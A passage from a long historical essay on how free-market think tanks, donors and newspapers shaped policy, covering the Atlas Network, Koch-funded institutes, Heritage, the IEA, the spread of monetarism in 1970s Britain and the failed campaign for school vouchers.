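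Atlas, now called the Atlas Network, has grown a great deal since then, but its number of partners has recently fallen. It counted more than 550 partner organisations in 2023. By May 2026 its website put the number at nearly 500, even though 34 new partners had joined in 2024 and 33 in 2025, so more than a hundred must have closed, left or dropped out of the count. Its grants rose from about $7 million a year in 2023 to more than $11 million in 2024, according to Atlas Network's *Financials*, and the 2026 website gives more than $10 million a year.

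At Atlas's first workshop, in 1983, Milton Friedman called academics the manufacturers of ideas and institutes the retailers. By this analogy, a think tank is itself a second-hand dealer. Twelve years later, according to Bast, Friedman complained that there were "too damn many think tanks" and not enough talent to staff them.

### Fink's production line

The economist Richard Fink was for many years chief adviser to Charles Koch, whose company, Koch Industries, has large oil refining and chemicals businesses. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink 2012), first published as a magazine article in 1996, took its model from Hayek's economics and did not mention the 1949 essay. In *Prices and Production* (1931), Hayek described an economy as a series of stages that turn raw materials into consumer goods. Fink applied this model to public policy, arguing that universities produce abstract theories,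 think tanks turn the theories into solutions to practical problems, and activist groups turn the solutions into proposals that citizens can understand and demand.

Fink wrote for donors who were choosing between academics, think tanks and activists, and he listed the faults of each. He said that academics may produce nothing tangible for decades and write mostly for one another. Think tanks, in his account, publish more than anyone could read and measure their success by their press cuttings, while activists lose sight of general principles and compromise too easily. He concluded that all three were necessary and that each made the others more useful.

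Fink left the people Hayek thought decisive out of his model. He gave no role to schoolteachers, clergymen or novelists, and mentioned the media only as customers for think tanks' proposals. In his model, donors pay organisations to do the persuading that Hayek expected convinced intellectuals to do. Fink's activist groups also build coalitions with special interests, whereas Hayek wanted liberals who were willing to offend such interests.

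Fink's analogy has a further difficulty, because ideas lack the prices that let firms in Hayek's economy coordinate the stages of production without an overall plan. A donor who funds all the stages therefore has to decide which theories are worth developing, which looks rather like the planning that Hayek opposed. Fink could have answered that every company plans its own production and that rival donors are free to back other ideas.

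Koch's organisations covered each stage. Fink and Koch founded the Mercatus Center, a research organisation at George Mason University, and Fink helped to start the activist groups Citizens for a Sound Economy and Americans for Prosperity. KochDocs, a website critical of Koch, points out in *1996 “Structure of Social Change” by Koch Industries Executive VP Richard Fink* (2019) that Fink's article left out Koch's money for politicians, whom his activist groups then pressed to support the policies. The omission matters because a donor who helps to elect a legislator has less need to change the climate of opinion first.

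### Writing for legislators, or from inside a party

Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, two congressional aides, founded the Heritage Foundation in 1973 with money from the brewer Joseph Coors. They were annoyed that an older think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, had held back a study of supersonic airliners until after the Senate voted on the subject, to avoid influencing the result. Heritage wanted to influence votes, so its staff wrote briefings short enough for a busy legislator to read and delivered them before the debate. Its best-known early publication, *Mandate for Leadership* (1981), offered the new Reagan administration about 2,000 proposals over some 1,100 pages. Heritage claimed that the administration adopted or began about 60% of them within a year.

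Bast defended this approach by arguing that many intellectuals favoured a powerful state because they expected to help run it, and so might be beyond persuasion. He thought businessmen, doctors, entertainers and elected officials could be easier to convince. Free-market groups that approached politicians directly in the 1980s often found them eager to cut government and short of advice on how to do it. Bast wrote that the politicians "were not waiting for a realignment of the intellectual class".

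The Brazilian mayors who acted on a 45-minute briefing make this believable. But a follower of Hayek would ask why American politicians were so receptive in the 1980s, and might credit thirty years of books and lectures. Inflation and slow growth in the 1970s could explain their receptiveness equally well.

Blundell heard the same question argued at an IEA lunch in 1986. Some guests thought the IEA had won its battle and should now copy Heritage by writing position papers and giving evidence to parliamentary committees. Others wanted it to keep publishing for intellectuals. Blundell leaned towards the second group. He thought the Fabians had rushed into government in 1945 and left nobody to defend their ideas, which had made the IEA's work easier.

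The Centre for Policy Studies (CPS) went further than Heritage by working inside a party. Keith Joseph, a former Conservative minister, founded it with Margaret Thatcher in 1974, after the Conservatives lost that February's election. Edward Heath, still the party leader, consented to what he understood as a study of successful market economies abroad, but Joseph wanted to convert the party. Alfred Sherman, a journalist and former communist who directed the centre's work, helped with Joseph's speeches that year.

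Thatcher, one of the centre's founders, led the party within a year and the country within five. No institute that waited for schoolteachers and novelists to spread its ideas could match this, but a donor could not have counted on it. In 1974 few people expected Thatcher to replace Heath, and if she had lost the leadership contest, the CPS might have had very little influence. Fisher did not want the IEA to have such a connection to a party. Blundell, who was not present, heard that Thatcher tried to persuade Fisher at the IEA's anniversary dinner in 1987 to let the party take over the institute. According to DeSmog's *Oil and Tobacco Explain Funding of Neoliberalism*, Fisher was appalled and refused.

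### The donor's choice

The following comparison is approximate, since the timings come from a handful of cases.

| What the donor pays for | Time to effect | What the donor can measure | Need for a friendly government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars and students (Volker Fund, IHS) | Decades | Books, doctorates, academic posts | Low |
| Papers for journalists and teachers (IEA) | Usually ten years or more | Sales, reviews, press coverage | Low until there is a law to pass |
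| Universities, think tanks and activists together (Koch) | Decades for theories, a few years for campaigns | Different results at each stage | Moderate, since activists can put pressure on opponents |
| Briefings for legislators (Heritage) | Weeks to a few years | Votes and proposals adopted | High for passing laws, lower for blocking them |
| Research inside a party (CPS) | One or two elections | Speeches and manifesto promises | Almost complete |

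Briefings and campaigns take effect sooner than scholarship, and their results are easier to measure. A donor who wants an annual report on results will therefore tend to move money from scholars to this work, even if Hayek was right that opinion begins with scholars.

Bast answered that the best choice depends on how far an issue has developed. He scored each kind of organisation from 0 to 10 for its influence at different stages. Traditional think tanks, which publish philosophy for intellectuals, scored 10 at the beginning and 2 at the end. Policy think tanks such as Heritage scored 10 in the middle and 2 before and after. Lobbyists scored 0 until the end, when they scored 10. These figures are Bast's guesses, not based on data. The principle is still sensible, because a lobbyist cannot promote a policy that nobody has devised, and another professor adds little once a minister has a bill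 ready.

Closeness to a government carries its own risks for a think tank. Heritage published a new *Mandate for Leadership* in 2023 as part of its Project 2025. Democrats used it against Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and he disowned it, though he later appointed several of its contributors. In Britain, the IEA's director welcomed Liz Truss's tax cuts in September 2022. When the markets reacted badly and she resigned within weeks, the institute shared the criticism, although it was formally independent of the Conservatives.

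### Tobacco, oil and anonymous donors

After the 1987 dinner, Ralph Harris wrote to British American Tobacco (BAT), British Petroleum and Esso asking for more money, and quoted Thatcher's tribute to the IEA in his letter to BAT's chairman, Patrick Sheehy. He wanted £600,000 to buy the institute's headquarters or another permanent home. DeSmog found that BAT agreed to give £10,000. British Petroleum gave £20,000 on top of its annual £10,000. The IEA refused state money on principle, but the state then owned 31% of British Petroleum. Esso gave considerably more, according to its former director of corporate affairs.

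The IEA remained close to the tobacco industry long afterwards. Rebecca Coombes reported in *Think tanks should come out of the shadows*, a May 2019 editorial in *The BMJ*, that British American Tobacco still supported the institute, which campaigned against sugar taxes and alcohol controls. Charities in Britain did not have to name their donors, and Coombes wanted the government to make think tanks publish a list. She also wanted broadcasters to insist on disclosure before inviting think tanks to debates. The IEA has long replied that its donors are entitled to privacy and have no say in its conclusions.

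The second part of that reply may well be true. Classical liberals have their own reasons to oppose a sugar tax, and Sheehy told DeSmog that BAT got nothing from its gifts except ideas and conversation. But he also said that shareholders benefited from a capitalist environment with as little regulation as possible. A tobacco company does not need to dictate a report if it can find economists who already believe what suits it, much as a newspaper owner can shape his paper by choosing the editor. The company's money then lets them publish more than equally sincere people who favour regulation.

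Hayek warned that support from businessmen brings a loss of credibility. Keeping donors' names secret may postpone that loss, but it can also make it worse. A journalist who knows from the start that a tobacco company supports an institute can take this into account when reading its paper on smoking. If he finds out later, he may also doubt the institute's papers on pensions and housing. The IEA has more to lose from such a discovery than a lobbying firm, because its method depends on journalists and teachers trusting its research.

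The Atlas Network says it takes no government money and relies on foundations, individuals and corporations. Chafuen recalls one exception, a United States Information Agency grant towards the 1983 workshop, for which Fisher apologised to an angry board member. DeSmog's *Atlas Network (Atlas Economic Research Foundation)* alleges that many of the network's members have supported climate science denial and campaigned against laws to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Atlas describes its partners as "wholly independent". This is a fair answer to the claim that Atlas gives them orders, but a weaker one to the charge that it helps them, since it chooses partners who share its principles and gives many of them grants and training.

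### Claiming the credit

Blundell told an audience at Heritage in 1989 that by the mid-1970s the British consensus was turning towards markets, and that it was "clear that the IEA was responsible". The foreword to his book quotes the Conservative politician Oliver Letwin, who wrote in 1994 that without Fisher there would have been no IEA, without the IEA no Thatcher and quite possibly no Reagan, and without Reagan's missile defence programme no economic collapse of the Soviet Union.

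Bast's claims for American think tanks are more specific but not much better supported. He listed policies with a name beside each, and credited welfare reform to Charles Murray of the Manhattan Institute. Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) proposed abolishing federal welfare for people of working age. The 1996 reform was much more modest, imposing time limits and work requirements. Murray may have made the reform easier to pass, but to show this Bast would have needed evidence about how legislators reached their decisions. He also listed only successes, so readers cannot tell how many well-funded proposals failed.

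Think tanks have a financial reason to make such claims. Harris used Thatcher's tribute to ask for money almost at once, and donors who have waited twenty years would like to hear that they helped change the country. Hayek's theory sets no limit on how long ideas take to affect policy, so an institute can take credit for any favourable law passed after it publishes. Bast admitted that some think tanks probably survive only because of the egos, loyalty or poor judgement of a few large benefactors.

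Some people in the movement made more modest claims. Michael Walker, who succeeded Fisher at the Fraser Institute, told the 1983 workshop that nobody can control when social change happens. He thought institutes should build a reputation for reliable research and be ready when people suddenly want new answers. His view is more plausible than Letwin's chain of events, but it means an institute may have to wait for a crisis it did nothing to cause.

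## The press and the arrival of monetarism in Britain

Monetarism is the best case for Hayek's theory because historians can name the people at almost every stage. Milton Friedman developed the doctrine in Chicago, the IEA published it in London, and journalists at some leading British newspapers took it up. A Labour government announced a target for money supply growth in 1976, and a Conservative one made such targets the centre of its economic policy in 1980. Hayek would have expected this order of events, but his theory also requires each group to have learned from the one before, and the evidence for that is much better at some stages than at others.

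Monetarism was not Hayek's doctrine. In the 1970s the IEA published his proposal that governments give up their monopoly on money. Ledger, in *A Transition From Here to There?*, complains that writers often treat free-market thinkers as a single bloc that influenced Thatcher. He finds her government's policies closer to Friedman's approach than to Hayek's, because Friedman was more willing to use the state to promote markets.

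Post-war governments used demand management to keep unemployment low. When inflation rose, they tried incomes policies, which limited wage and price increases by law or by agreement with the unions. Friedman argued that neither worked for long. Higher government spending may reduce unemployment at first, but once workers expect prices to rise they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to roughly its old level with inflation higher than before. Keeping unemployment low permanently would require ever faster inflation. Unions could raise their own members' wages, but in his view they could not keep prices in general rising unless the authorities let the money supply grow.

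Nelson (2017), in *Reaffirming the Influence of Milton Friedman on U.K. Economic Policy*, quotes Friedman's conclusion that monetary restraint is "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for controlling inflation". Most of the disagreement was over the word "sufficient". Many politicians accepted that too much money could cause inflation, but few thought a government could stop it without also restraining wages.

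### From Chicago to London

Alan Walters, a professor at the LSE, had been repeating Friedman's American research with British data. The IEA published his *Money in Boom and Slump* in 1969, and Steve Davies, the IEA historian, calls it one of the first systematic academic statements of the argument in Britain. Friedman gave the institute's Wincott lecture the following year. Lionel Robbins, who had brought Hayek to London four decades earlier, wrote a mostly favourable introduction to the printed version.

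The lecture changed the IEA as well as its readers. Harris and Seldon had known Friedman through the Mont Pelerin Society since the early 1960s, and the institute had already published papers on money and exchange rates. But Davies finds no fundamental attack on incomes policy in the institute's publications before the very end of the 1960s. From 1971 the IEA campaigned against wage controls and against managing demand to achieve full employment.

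British journalists had begun discussing Friedman before either publication. In *The Evolution of British Monetarism*, Aled Davies (2012) describes the wide coverage the financial press gave to Friedman's 1968 paper on the role of monetary policy. That October Samuel Brittan, economics editor of the *Financial Times*, published an article called "Money Supply: the great debate", and readers argued about it in the letters pages until January. The monthly magazine *The Banker* gave much of its December issue to the subject, including a piece by Friedman.

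British interest in the money supply came partly from intellectual curiosity and partly from the country's need for support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Britain had devalued the pound in November 1967, and IMF officials took the money supply seriously. In October 1968 the stockbrokers W. Greenwell & Co. told their clients to study the money supply because the IMF and foreign central bankers thought it important. In 1969 the government promised the IMF that it would restrain a related measure, domestic credit expansion.

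The IEA therefore joined a debate already under way. Steve Davies agrees, and calls the institute one of several channels between America and Britain. He thinks Conservative politicians learned more from their contacts with the Republican Party.

### Converts at The Times and the Telegraph

*Well grubbed, old mole!* (Petley, 2021) gives the fullest account of the newspapers' part in monetarism's arrival, covering *The Times* and the *Daily* and *Sunday Telegraph* from the 1960s to the 1980s. The *Daily Telegraph* came first, under Maurice Green, its editor from 1964 to 1974. Green had trained as an economist and belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, and his deputy, Colin Welch, shared his views. During the 1960s they printed more than 60 articles by Arthur Seldon, about one every two months.

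Green also recruited sympathetic writers, including Alfred Sherman, who later directed the Centre for Policy Studies. Green thus set the paper's line through hiring, which Hayek's second premise overlooks. Petley adds that most national papers already leaned towards the Conservatives, and that their owners were struggling with powerful print unions. These owners had their own reasons to like a doctrine that promised to weaken organised labour.

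Seldon's articles don't quite fit Hayek's picture of transmission either. He wrote them himself, so he needed an editor to give him space more than a journalist to absorb and repeat his ideas. The *Telegraph*'s readers were also largely Conservatives. Richard Cockett, whom Petley quotes, thought the paper mattered because it introduced the IEA's philosophy to the people who later made it a force within the party. That is plausible, but it is a claim about influence on a few hundred thousand party supporters, which is much smaller than a claim that the paper won over the public.

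Peter Jay of *The Times* is harder to explain by his employers' interests. He supported Labour and believed in market socialism, which combines competitive markets with some form of social ownership. In 1969, when Jay had been economics editor for two years, the paper's editor, William Rees-Mogg, sent him to Washington to report on the American economy. There he became interested in Friedman's ideas. Rees-Mogg later called sending him "the most influential decision I took as editor".

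Jay was an intellectual in Hayek's sense, and he passed on Friedman's ideas out of conviction. He seems to have picked them up in America, and it is uncertain whether the IEA helped convert him. The institute did give him another platform. His work with it included joint pamphlets, symposia and the 1975 Wincott lecture, in which he argued that the post-war political economy was visibly breaking down.

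Rees-Mogg came to accept monetarism in 1973, after Jay had been writing about it for several years. He published a book on inflation in 1974, attended Mont Pelerin meetings and eventually wanted a return to the gold standard. He seems to have been one intermediary persuaded by another, although inflation was already a serious problem and he may have been reacting to that.

Petley left out the *Financial Times*, partly because it had a specialist readership and partly because Brittan was much more critical of monetarism, and of how politicians used it, than writers on the other papers. Steve Davies lists Brittan first among the journalists who became important advocates, but he has in mind a whole set of ideas, including floating exchange rates and an end to wage controls as well as control of the money supply. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because a writer could support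 much of that and still doubt that monetary targets would work as politicians promised.

Hayek assumed that intermediaries spread the ideas they believe in, but Brittan opened a national argument about the money supply while keeping some distance from the monetarists. If critical discussion helped to make monetarism respectable, an account of its spread that leaves out Brittan and counts only convinced journalists is incomplete.

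Petley's evidence is mainly what the papers printed, who wrote for them, and what participants and historians later said about them. It shows that regular readers would have met monetarist arguments many times, but not how many changed their minds. Petley says that the papers' effect on opinion is "difficult to gauge, let alone quantify". He still thinks that denying any influence would be as unwarranted as asserting a direct effect, given the number of articles and their favourable tone.

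Some of the praise the IEA received is less independent than it seems. Blundell noted that in 1976 *The Times* had called the institute the source of much of the most influential economic thinking, but the words come from a signed column by Ronald Butt, a firm admirer of Thatcher. Better testimony comes from three Conservative chancellors, Geoffrey Howe, Nigel Lawson and Norman Lamont, who told the historian Daniel Stedman Jones that Jay's journalism had helped turn opinion against Keynesian methods. They were speaking decades later, and were probably thinking of the opinion of people like themselves.

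### Keith Joseph's conversion

Keith Joseph had served in Edward Heath's government, which let the money supply grow very fast and then imposed controls on wages and prices. After it lost office, he announced that "it was only in April 1974 that I was converted to Conservatism" (quoted in the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics*, 2014). In a speech at Upminster that June, he blamed thirty years of intervention by both parties for Britain's economic weakness, and *The Times* printed nearly the whole speech.

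Joseph turned to inflation in a speech at Preston on 5 September, published as *Inflation is Caused by Governments* (1974). He warned that it was "threatening to destroy our society". He argued that ministers had created it by expanding demand whenever they feared unemployment, and that the cure was to control the budget deficit and the money supply. In *Death of an incomes policy* (1974), published in *The Spectator* the next week, Russell Lewis wrote that the speech marked Joseph's "total conversion" to monetarism.

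*The Times* gave Joseph extraordinary help. Jay wrote the news report himself, under the headline *Sir Keith Joseph blames full employment policies for inflation* (1974). The paper printed the full text of the speech opposite a leading article, *The Sharp Shock of Truth* (1974), which called the main lines of his argument "unquestionably right". Weeks of letters followed, by no means all of them favourable. Wayne Parsons, a historian of the financial press, considers the speech a turning point in British economic debate.

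The newspapers publicised Joseph's conversion, but other people had persuaded him. According to DeSmog's *How the Neoliberal Dream Became the Reality of Thatcherism*, he had relied on Ralph Harris to teach him economics and read a stack of books and articles that the IEA recommended. He also acknowledged that talking with Walters had helped make him a monetarist. He learned directly from experts and campaigners, much as the Brazilian mayors did, and journalists then reported what he said. Hayek's account places politicians at the end of the process, but Joseph was spreading the idea before most of the public had heard of it.

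A defender of Hayek could answer that Harris was an intellectual by Hayek's definition, and that Joseph might not have gone to him without the ten years of free-market articles in the *Telegraph*. Nobody can rule this out, but Joseph's own explanation was that he had looked back at what his government had done and concluded it was wrong.

How much Joseph owed to Friedman is disputed. Joseph said in September 1974 that the evolution of his views "owes little to" Friedman. Nelson calls this implausible, since Joseph cited an article by Friedman that same year and took advice from Walters, whose research followed Friedman's closely. Forder (2016) argues in *Friedman's lack of influence on British economic policy* that Friedman had no special influence in Britain in the 1970s or 1980s. He attributes the belief that Friedman did partly to Friedman's admirers but mainly to Thatcher's opponents,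 who hoped to taint her by association with Friedman.

Nelson has the stronger argument about Joseph, because the citation is hard to explain away. He is less even-handed with other politicians, accepting their statements that they learned from Friedman but looking for motives behind their denials. Both kinds of statement could be misleading, since a politician may want to look independent at one time and well read at another.

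Thatcher's case is clearer. In 1968 she still thought unions' wage demands could be a separate cause of inflation. Walters and Jay both remembered her learning about monetarism in 1974 and 1975. She read Friedman, went to lunches at the IEA, and said of Jay, "I've been an economic disciple of his for years". Few leading politicians have described a newspaper writer's influence so plainly, although Jay had also talked to her in person.

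Thatcher became party leader partly by luck. The free-market Conservatives had expected Joseph to stand against Heath. In October 1974 he gave a speech in Edgbaston about poor and badly educated mothers, whom he described as "least fitted" to have children. The outcry ended his chances, and Thatcher stood because he would not do so himself.

### Callaghan's speech and the bond market

The most famous rejection of demand management was the Labour prime minister James Callaghan's speech to his party's conference in September 1976, the key passages of which Jay wrote. Callaghan said that the "cosy world" of guaranteed full employment had gone. The country had once believed it could spend its way out of a recession, he said, but each attempt had led to higher inflation and then to higher unemployment.

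Jay was then still at *The Times* and was married to Callaghan's daughter. He had been advising Callaghan during the crises of the 1970s. So Jay, who did more than any other journalist to spread monetarism in the British press, influenced policy by drafting a speech for his father-in-law. His columns may have given him the standing to do so, but this route bypassed the voters and depended on a family connection that no campaigner could have arranged.

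The speech also came after the policy, since Denis Healey, the chancellor, had told Parliament on 22 July that the money supply should grow by about 12% that year. Nelson dates the first announcement even earlier, to the April budget. Both dates are well before the $3.9 billion loan Britain negotiated with the IMF that autumn, so the loan cannot be the reason for the first target. When the IMF set conditions in December, it asked for a limit on domestic credit expansion, not on the money supply as such.

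Aled Davies used Treasury and Bank of England papers to find out why Healey adopted a monetary target, and the papers contain little sign of intellectual conversion. Two Treasury officials wrote in January 1976 that the monetarist approach was "neither proven empirically nor intellectually convincing". *The long road to 1981* quotes a 1970 briefing for the incoming government, which said that officials' new interest in money "did not represent conversion to Friedmanism". Bank officials were keener on a target, and one liked the idea of "a tighter rope around the Chancellor's neck".

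The pressure for a published money supply target came from investors in gilts, the bonds through which the British government borrows. They had started to use the money supply to judge whether a government was serious about inflation, especially after fixed exchange rates, their usual test, collapsed in the early 1970s. In January 1976 the Downing Street Policy Unit told the prime minister that some people in the City believed a rising money supply led to inflation, "whether correctly or incorrectly does not matter". Sterling began to fall that spring. In July Douglas Wass, the Treasury's most senior official, concluded, "Since we cannot afford failure we must have the target," although he disliked the idea of publishing one.

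Once the target existed, investors could enforce it. If the money supply grew too fast, they expected the government to raise interest rates. Higher rates reduce the price of existing bonds, so investors had reason to wait before buying. But when the government could not sell bonds, it had to borrow from the banks, which made the money supply grow faster. In late 1977 investors stopped buying bonds until the Bank of England raised its lending rate from 5% to 7%. Callaghan complained to a colleague the next year that there was "a lot of funny business going on" between the City and the government.

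These investors did not have to believe in monetarism. A fund manager who thought the theory was nonsense would still have lost money by ignoring it if ministers and other investors were acting on it. This differs from Hayek's fourth premise, that people accept a set of beliefs because they heard them from people they trust.

The evidence supports part of Hayek's theory, because someone still had to persuade investors that the money supply mattered. Gordon Pepper of Greenwell's wrote a monetary bulletin that fund managers followed closely, and Walters wrote for another broker's clients while advising Conservative politicians. In December 1975 a joint Treasury and Bank working party complained that much editorial comment in newspapers was "overwhelmingly monetarist in a crude way" and was making investors more nervous. This is the best evidence of the press affecting monetary policy, because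 it comes from officials who disagreed with the journalists, wrote at the time and had no reputation to protect. The effect they described worked through the price of government borrowing and took months, whereas Hayek had imagined ideas changing the opinions of a whole society over decades.

### Why the 1970s?

Inflation is the simplest explanation for the timing. British prices rose by about a quarter in 1975, and unemployment was rising as well. Many economists had expected governments to be able to reduce one by accepting more of the other. Monetarists could point to the money supply, which had grown by about 60% in the two years from late 1971. Friedman's research suggested that inflation would follow after a delay of up to two years. Oil prices had also quadrupled, so the case was less clear than monetarists claimed. But their explanation was easy to understand, and they could use it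 to blame a particular government.

In March 1975 Healey, the Labour chancellor, told Parliament that the main cause of inflation was the excessive growth of the money supply in the Conservatives' last year in office. He did not accept monetarism as a whole, but by using its argument against his opponents he probably did as much as any pamphlet to convince investors that the money supply mattered.

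The politician Enoch Powell had been making the argument for much longer. In January 1958 he and the two other Treasury ministers resigned in protest at higher spending that he thought would cause inflation. During the 1960s he argued that inflation was a monetary problem that wage controls could not solve. Steve Davies writes that the IEA took up an approach Powell had already begun to set out, and that politicians like him did as much as intellectuals or think tanks to make these ideas prominent.

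Powell claimed to have arrived at monetarism without Friedman. Nelson doubts this too, because Robbins advised the Treasury in 1957 and already admired Friedman's work. But the idea that prices follow the quantity of money goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, so Powell could have found it in many places. He also belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society for a time, so he was not an outsider. Still, he campaigned for monetarism for more than ten years before governments acted on it, which shows that a politician could do what Hayek thought was the intellectuals' job.

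In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1993) tried to explain how inflation, politicians and the press were connected. He argued that officials normally work within a "policy paradigm", a shared framework that defines their goals, the tools they can use and what counts as a problem. They often change a tax rate or try a new tool without leaving the framework. A change of paradigm is rarer and replaces the goals themselves, as when controlling inflation took the place of full employment.

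In Hall's account, a paradigm starts to break down when it cannot explain events, such as inflation and unemployment rising together. Officials try to adjust the paradigm, and when that fails they lose their authority as experts. Outsiders can then challenge them in public. In the 1970s journalists, brokers and academics offered competing advice, and the political parties took up the argument. After winning the 1979 election, the Conservatives could choose which experts to believe, and Thatcher made Walters her economic adviser in 1981.

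In Hall's account, the press matters, but only after the old doctrine has failed in practice. The account also explains how monetarism could become government policy while much of the economics profession still rejected it. In March 1981, 364 economists signed a public statement condemning the government's approach. Hayek had described a similar pattern in 1949, when he complained that intellectuals had spread the views of a minority of economists who favoured socialism. In the 1970s, British journalists did the same for a minority who favoured monetarism.

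The events of 1976 do not fit Hall's model so neatly, because Labour adopted a monetarist tool while keeping its incomes policy and most of its old goals. In *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, Pemberton and Oliver revised his model to allow for such cases. They argue that a paradigm can fail without being completely replaced, and that disputes over ideas among officials can matter as much as those between parties.

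Friedman thought that only a crisis produces real change. He wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around" at the time, so his task was to develop alternatives and keep them available until they were needed. On this view, intellectuals have less to do than Hayek thought. They don't have to persuade the public, or even most other intellectuals, as long as someone has worked out an alternative and enough influential people have heard of it.

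Friedman's view fits the British evidence better than Hayek's, but it doesn't explain why one available idea wins over another. In 1976 the left of the Labour Party also had a plan ready, based on import controls and more public ownership, but Britain's creditors would have hated it. The crisis made some change of policy likely, and because the government had to borrow, its lenders narrowed the choice.

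### Twenty-four years

The IEA's supporters can point out that 24 years passed between its founding in 1955 and Thatcher's election in 1979, which is fairly close to the 27 to 31 years that Hayek's dates imply for British socialism.

The resemblance is misleading because the two periods start at different points. Hayek's begins around the First World War, when intellectuals had already adopted socialism. For monetarism, the equivalent date would more fairly be Jay's visit to Washington in 1969 or Rees-Mogg's conversion in 1973, although even then only some intellectuals had been converted. It cannot be 1955, when the IEA had barely begun and had no monetarist programme. Counting from 1969 or 1973 gives a delay of three to seven years before Healey's target and six to ten before Thatcher took office.

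Such a short delay suggests that something besides gradual persuasion changed people's minds, probably rapid inflation. The converts' ages also fit poorly with Keynes's belief that few people take up new economic theories after 25 or 30. Rees-Mogg was in his mid-forties when he changed his mind, Thatcher was about 49 and Joseph was 56.

### The fate of the monetary targets

The Thatcher government went much further than Healey. It gave up incomes policy and relied on monetary policy to bring inflation down. In March 1980 it published a four-year plan, the Medium Term Financial Strategy. The plan set targets for £M3, a measure of the money supply made up of cash and sterling bank deposits. It aimed to reduce £M3's annual growth from 7–11% in the first year to 4–8% in 1983–84, and government borrowing from 3.75% of national income to 1.5%.

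£M3 badly overshot its target range in the first year, partly because the government had removed controls on banks and on moving money abroad. Friedman had already objected that ministers were relying on interest rates and the budget when they should have been controlling the monetary base, which consists of cash and the banks' reserves. £M3 did meet its target in 1982–83, but in Thatcher's second term the government shifted its emphasis to the monetary base. By the mid-1980s Lawson, by then chancellor, wanted to guide policy by the exchange rate.

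Inflation fell from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, while unemployment rose to three million. Nick Macpherson, a former head of the Treasury, credits "old-fashioned deflation" through high interest rates and tight budgets. A monetarist could reply that high interest rates are one way to slow the growth of money. But £M3, the measure the government had chosen, was a poor guide, because inflation fell sharply soon after £M3 had grown much too fast. Friedman eventually conceded that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success".

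The more general idea that monetary policy should control inflation lasted longer. British governments stopped trying to cure inflation by controlling wages and instead used monetary policy to target the money supply, the exchange rate or, from 1992, inflation itself. Labour kept this approach when it returned to office in 1997 and gave the Bank of England control of interest rates.

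## Where the same method failed, and what historians credit instead

The IEA campaigned even longer for education vouchers than for control of the money supply. Arthur Seldon edited both sets of papers, in the same format and for much the same readers, and both causes had supporters in the cabinet after 1979. But no British government has given parents vouchers for schools. If publishing for intellectuals explains the success of monetarism, it should also have worked for vouchers, unless the two campaigns differed in some other way.

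### Education vouchers

A school voucher is worth roughly the cost of a place at a state school. Parents can spend it at the school they choose, including a private one in most versions, so schools have to attract pupils to get funding. Milton Friedman proposed the scheme in 1955. The IEA published a British case for it by the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman in 1964, and E.G. West's *Education and the State* in 1965. Seldon returned to the subject repeatedly over the next twenty years. His wife Marjorie chaired a pressure group, Friends of the Education Voucher Experiment in Representative Regions (FEVER).

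Keith Joseph became education secretary in 1981 and said publicly that he was attracted to vouchers. His officials listed practical objections, and he invited two education lobbies, including FEVER, to suggest answers. Fourteen academics responded. Colin Robinson, who edited Seldon's *Introducing Market Forces into “Public” Services* (2005), reports that the officials never replied to the academics' specific points.

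The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Education (Wider parental choice; education vouchers)* (2013) lists the papers that reached the prime minister's office at the time. In November 1982 her Policy Unit, a small group of advisers in Downing Street, told her that the bureaucracy's opposition had been "fierce and unremitting" at every step. Three months later the unit told her that Joseph's latest draft of his own plan was "obviously politically dangerous" and "both unjust and unnecessary". James Prior, the Northern Ireland secretary, thought the idea inappropriate there. Nicholas Ridley, a free-market Treasury minister, complained by contrast, in a minute released in 2013, that a paper of Joseph's was "too timid".

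In February 1983, Joseph told MPs that he had held informal talks with councillors about pilot schemes, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In April an MP pointed to "widespread opposition and minimal support" and asked him to drop the subject. Joseph replied that the case for vouchers had not yet "been explicitly put" (Hansard, 1983). He presumably meant that the government had published no scheme, since the IEA had been putting the case for 19 years. That autumn he declared the voucher dead at the Conservative Party conference, according to an account in The Independent 12 years later.

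Joseph gave his reasons in a written answer in June 1984 (Hansard, 1984). Schooling had to remain free, compulsory and of an acceptable standard. He thought that guaranteeing all three under a voucher system would take so much state funding and regulation that administration would be as heavy as before. Pilot schemes would need legislation, and he doubted that they could show within a reasonable time whether vouchers worked.

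Seldon did not believe these were the real reasons. In *The Riddle of the Voucher* (1986) he drew on the exchange between officials and academics, FEVER's records and confidential conversations with people close to the decision. He explained the defeat through public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests, like anyone else. Civil servants would have lost control of schools to parents, and many teachers disliked the idea of answering to parents. Ministers needed their civil servants' cooperation on everything else, so they were unwilling to fight them over vouchers. Seldon concluded that a good idea will not succeed "simply because a Government of sympathetic politicians is furnished with the intellectual argument".

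Seldon had once compared the IEA to artillery aimed at intellectuals, but he now differed sharply from Hayek, holding that organised interests could stop an idea even after it had persuaded the minister in charge. His essays in *The IEA, the LSE, and the Influence of Ideas* (2005) show that he had been moving towards this view for some time. In 1981 he wrote that ideas were necessary but needed what John Stuart Mill called "conspiring circumstances". By 1989 he thought an idea's adoption depended on interests, chance and "the accident of exceptional individuals".

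The Policy Unit's complaint about the bureaucracy and a 1992 letter from Joseph to Peacock both support Seldon's explanation. Joseph thought that some unions and the educational establishment would probably have deliberately wrecked any experiment. But most reforms have organised opponents. Heath abolished resale price maintenance despite the shopkeepers' opposition, and Thatcher's government removed many of the trade unions' legal protections. The Policy Unit, which called the plan dangerous, had no schools to run and no jobs in education to protect. Fear of the voters is not an obvious explanation either, because Joseph gave up a few months after the Conservatives won a 144-seat majority.

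Merrifield (2014), who favours vouchers, offers another explanation in *The 1979 UK Experience*. He thinks ministers backed away because supporters had only theoretical arguments and nobody wanted to take the political risk of going first. He cites no documents from inside the government, but his account fits Joseph's worry about pilot schemes. Monetarists could at least show ministers figures for money and prices over many decades, while voucher supporters had no comparable record to justify reorganising the schooling of millions of children.

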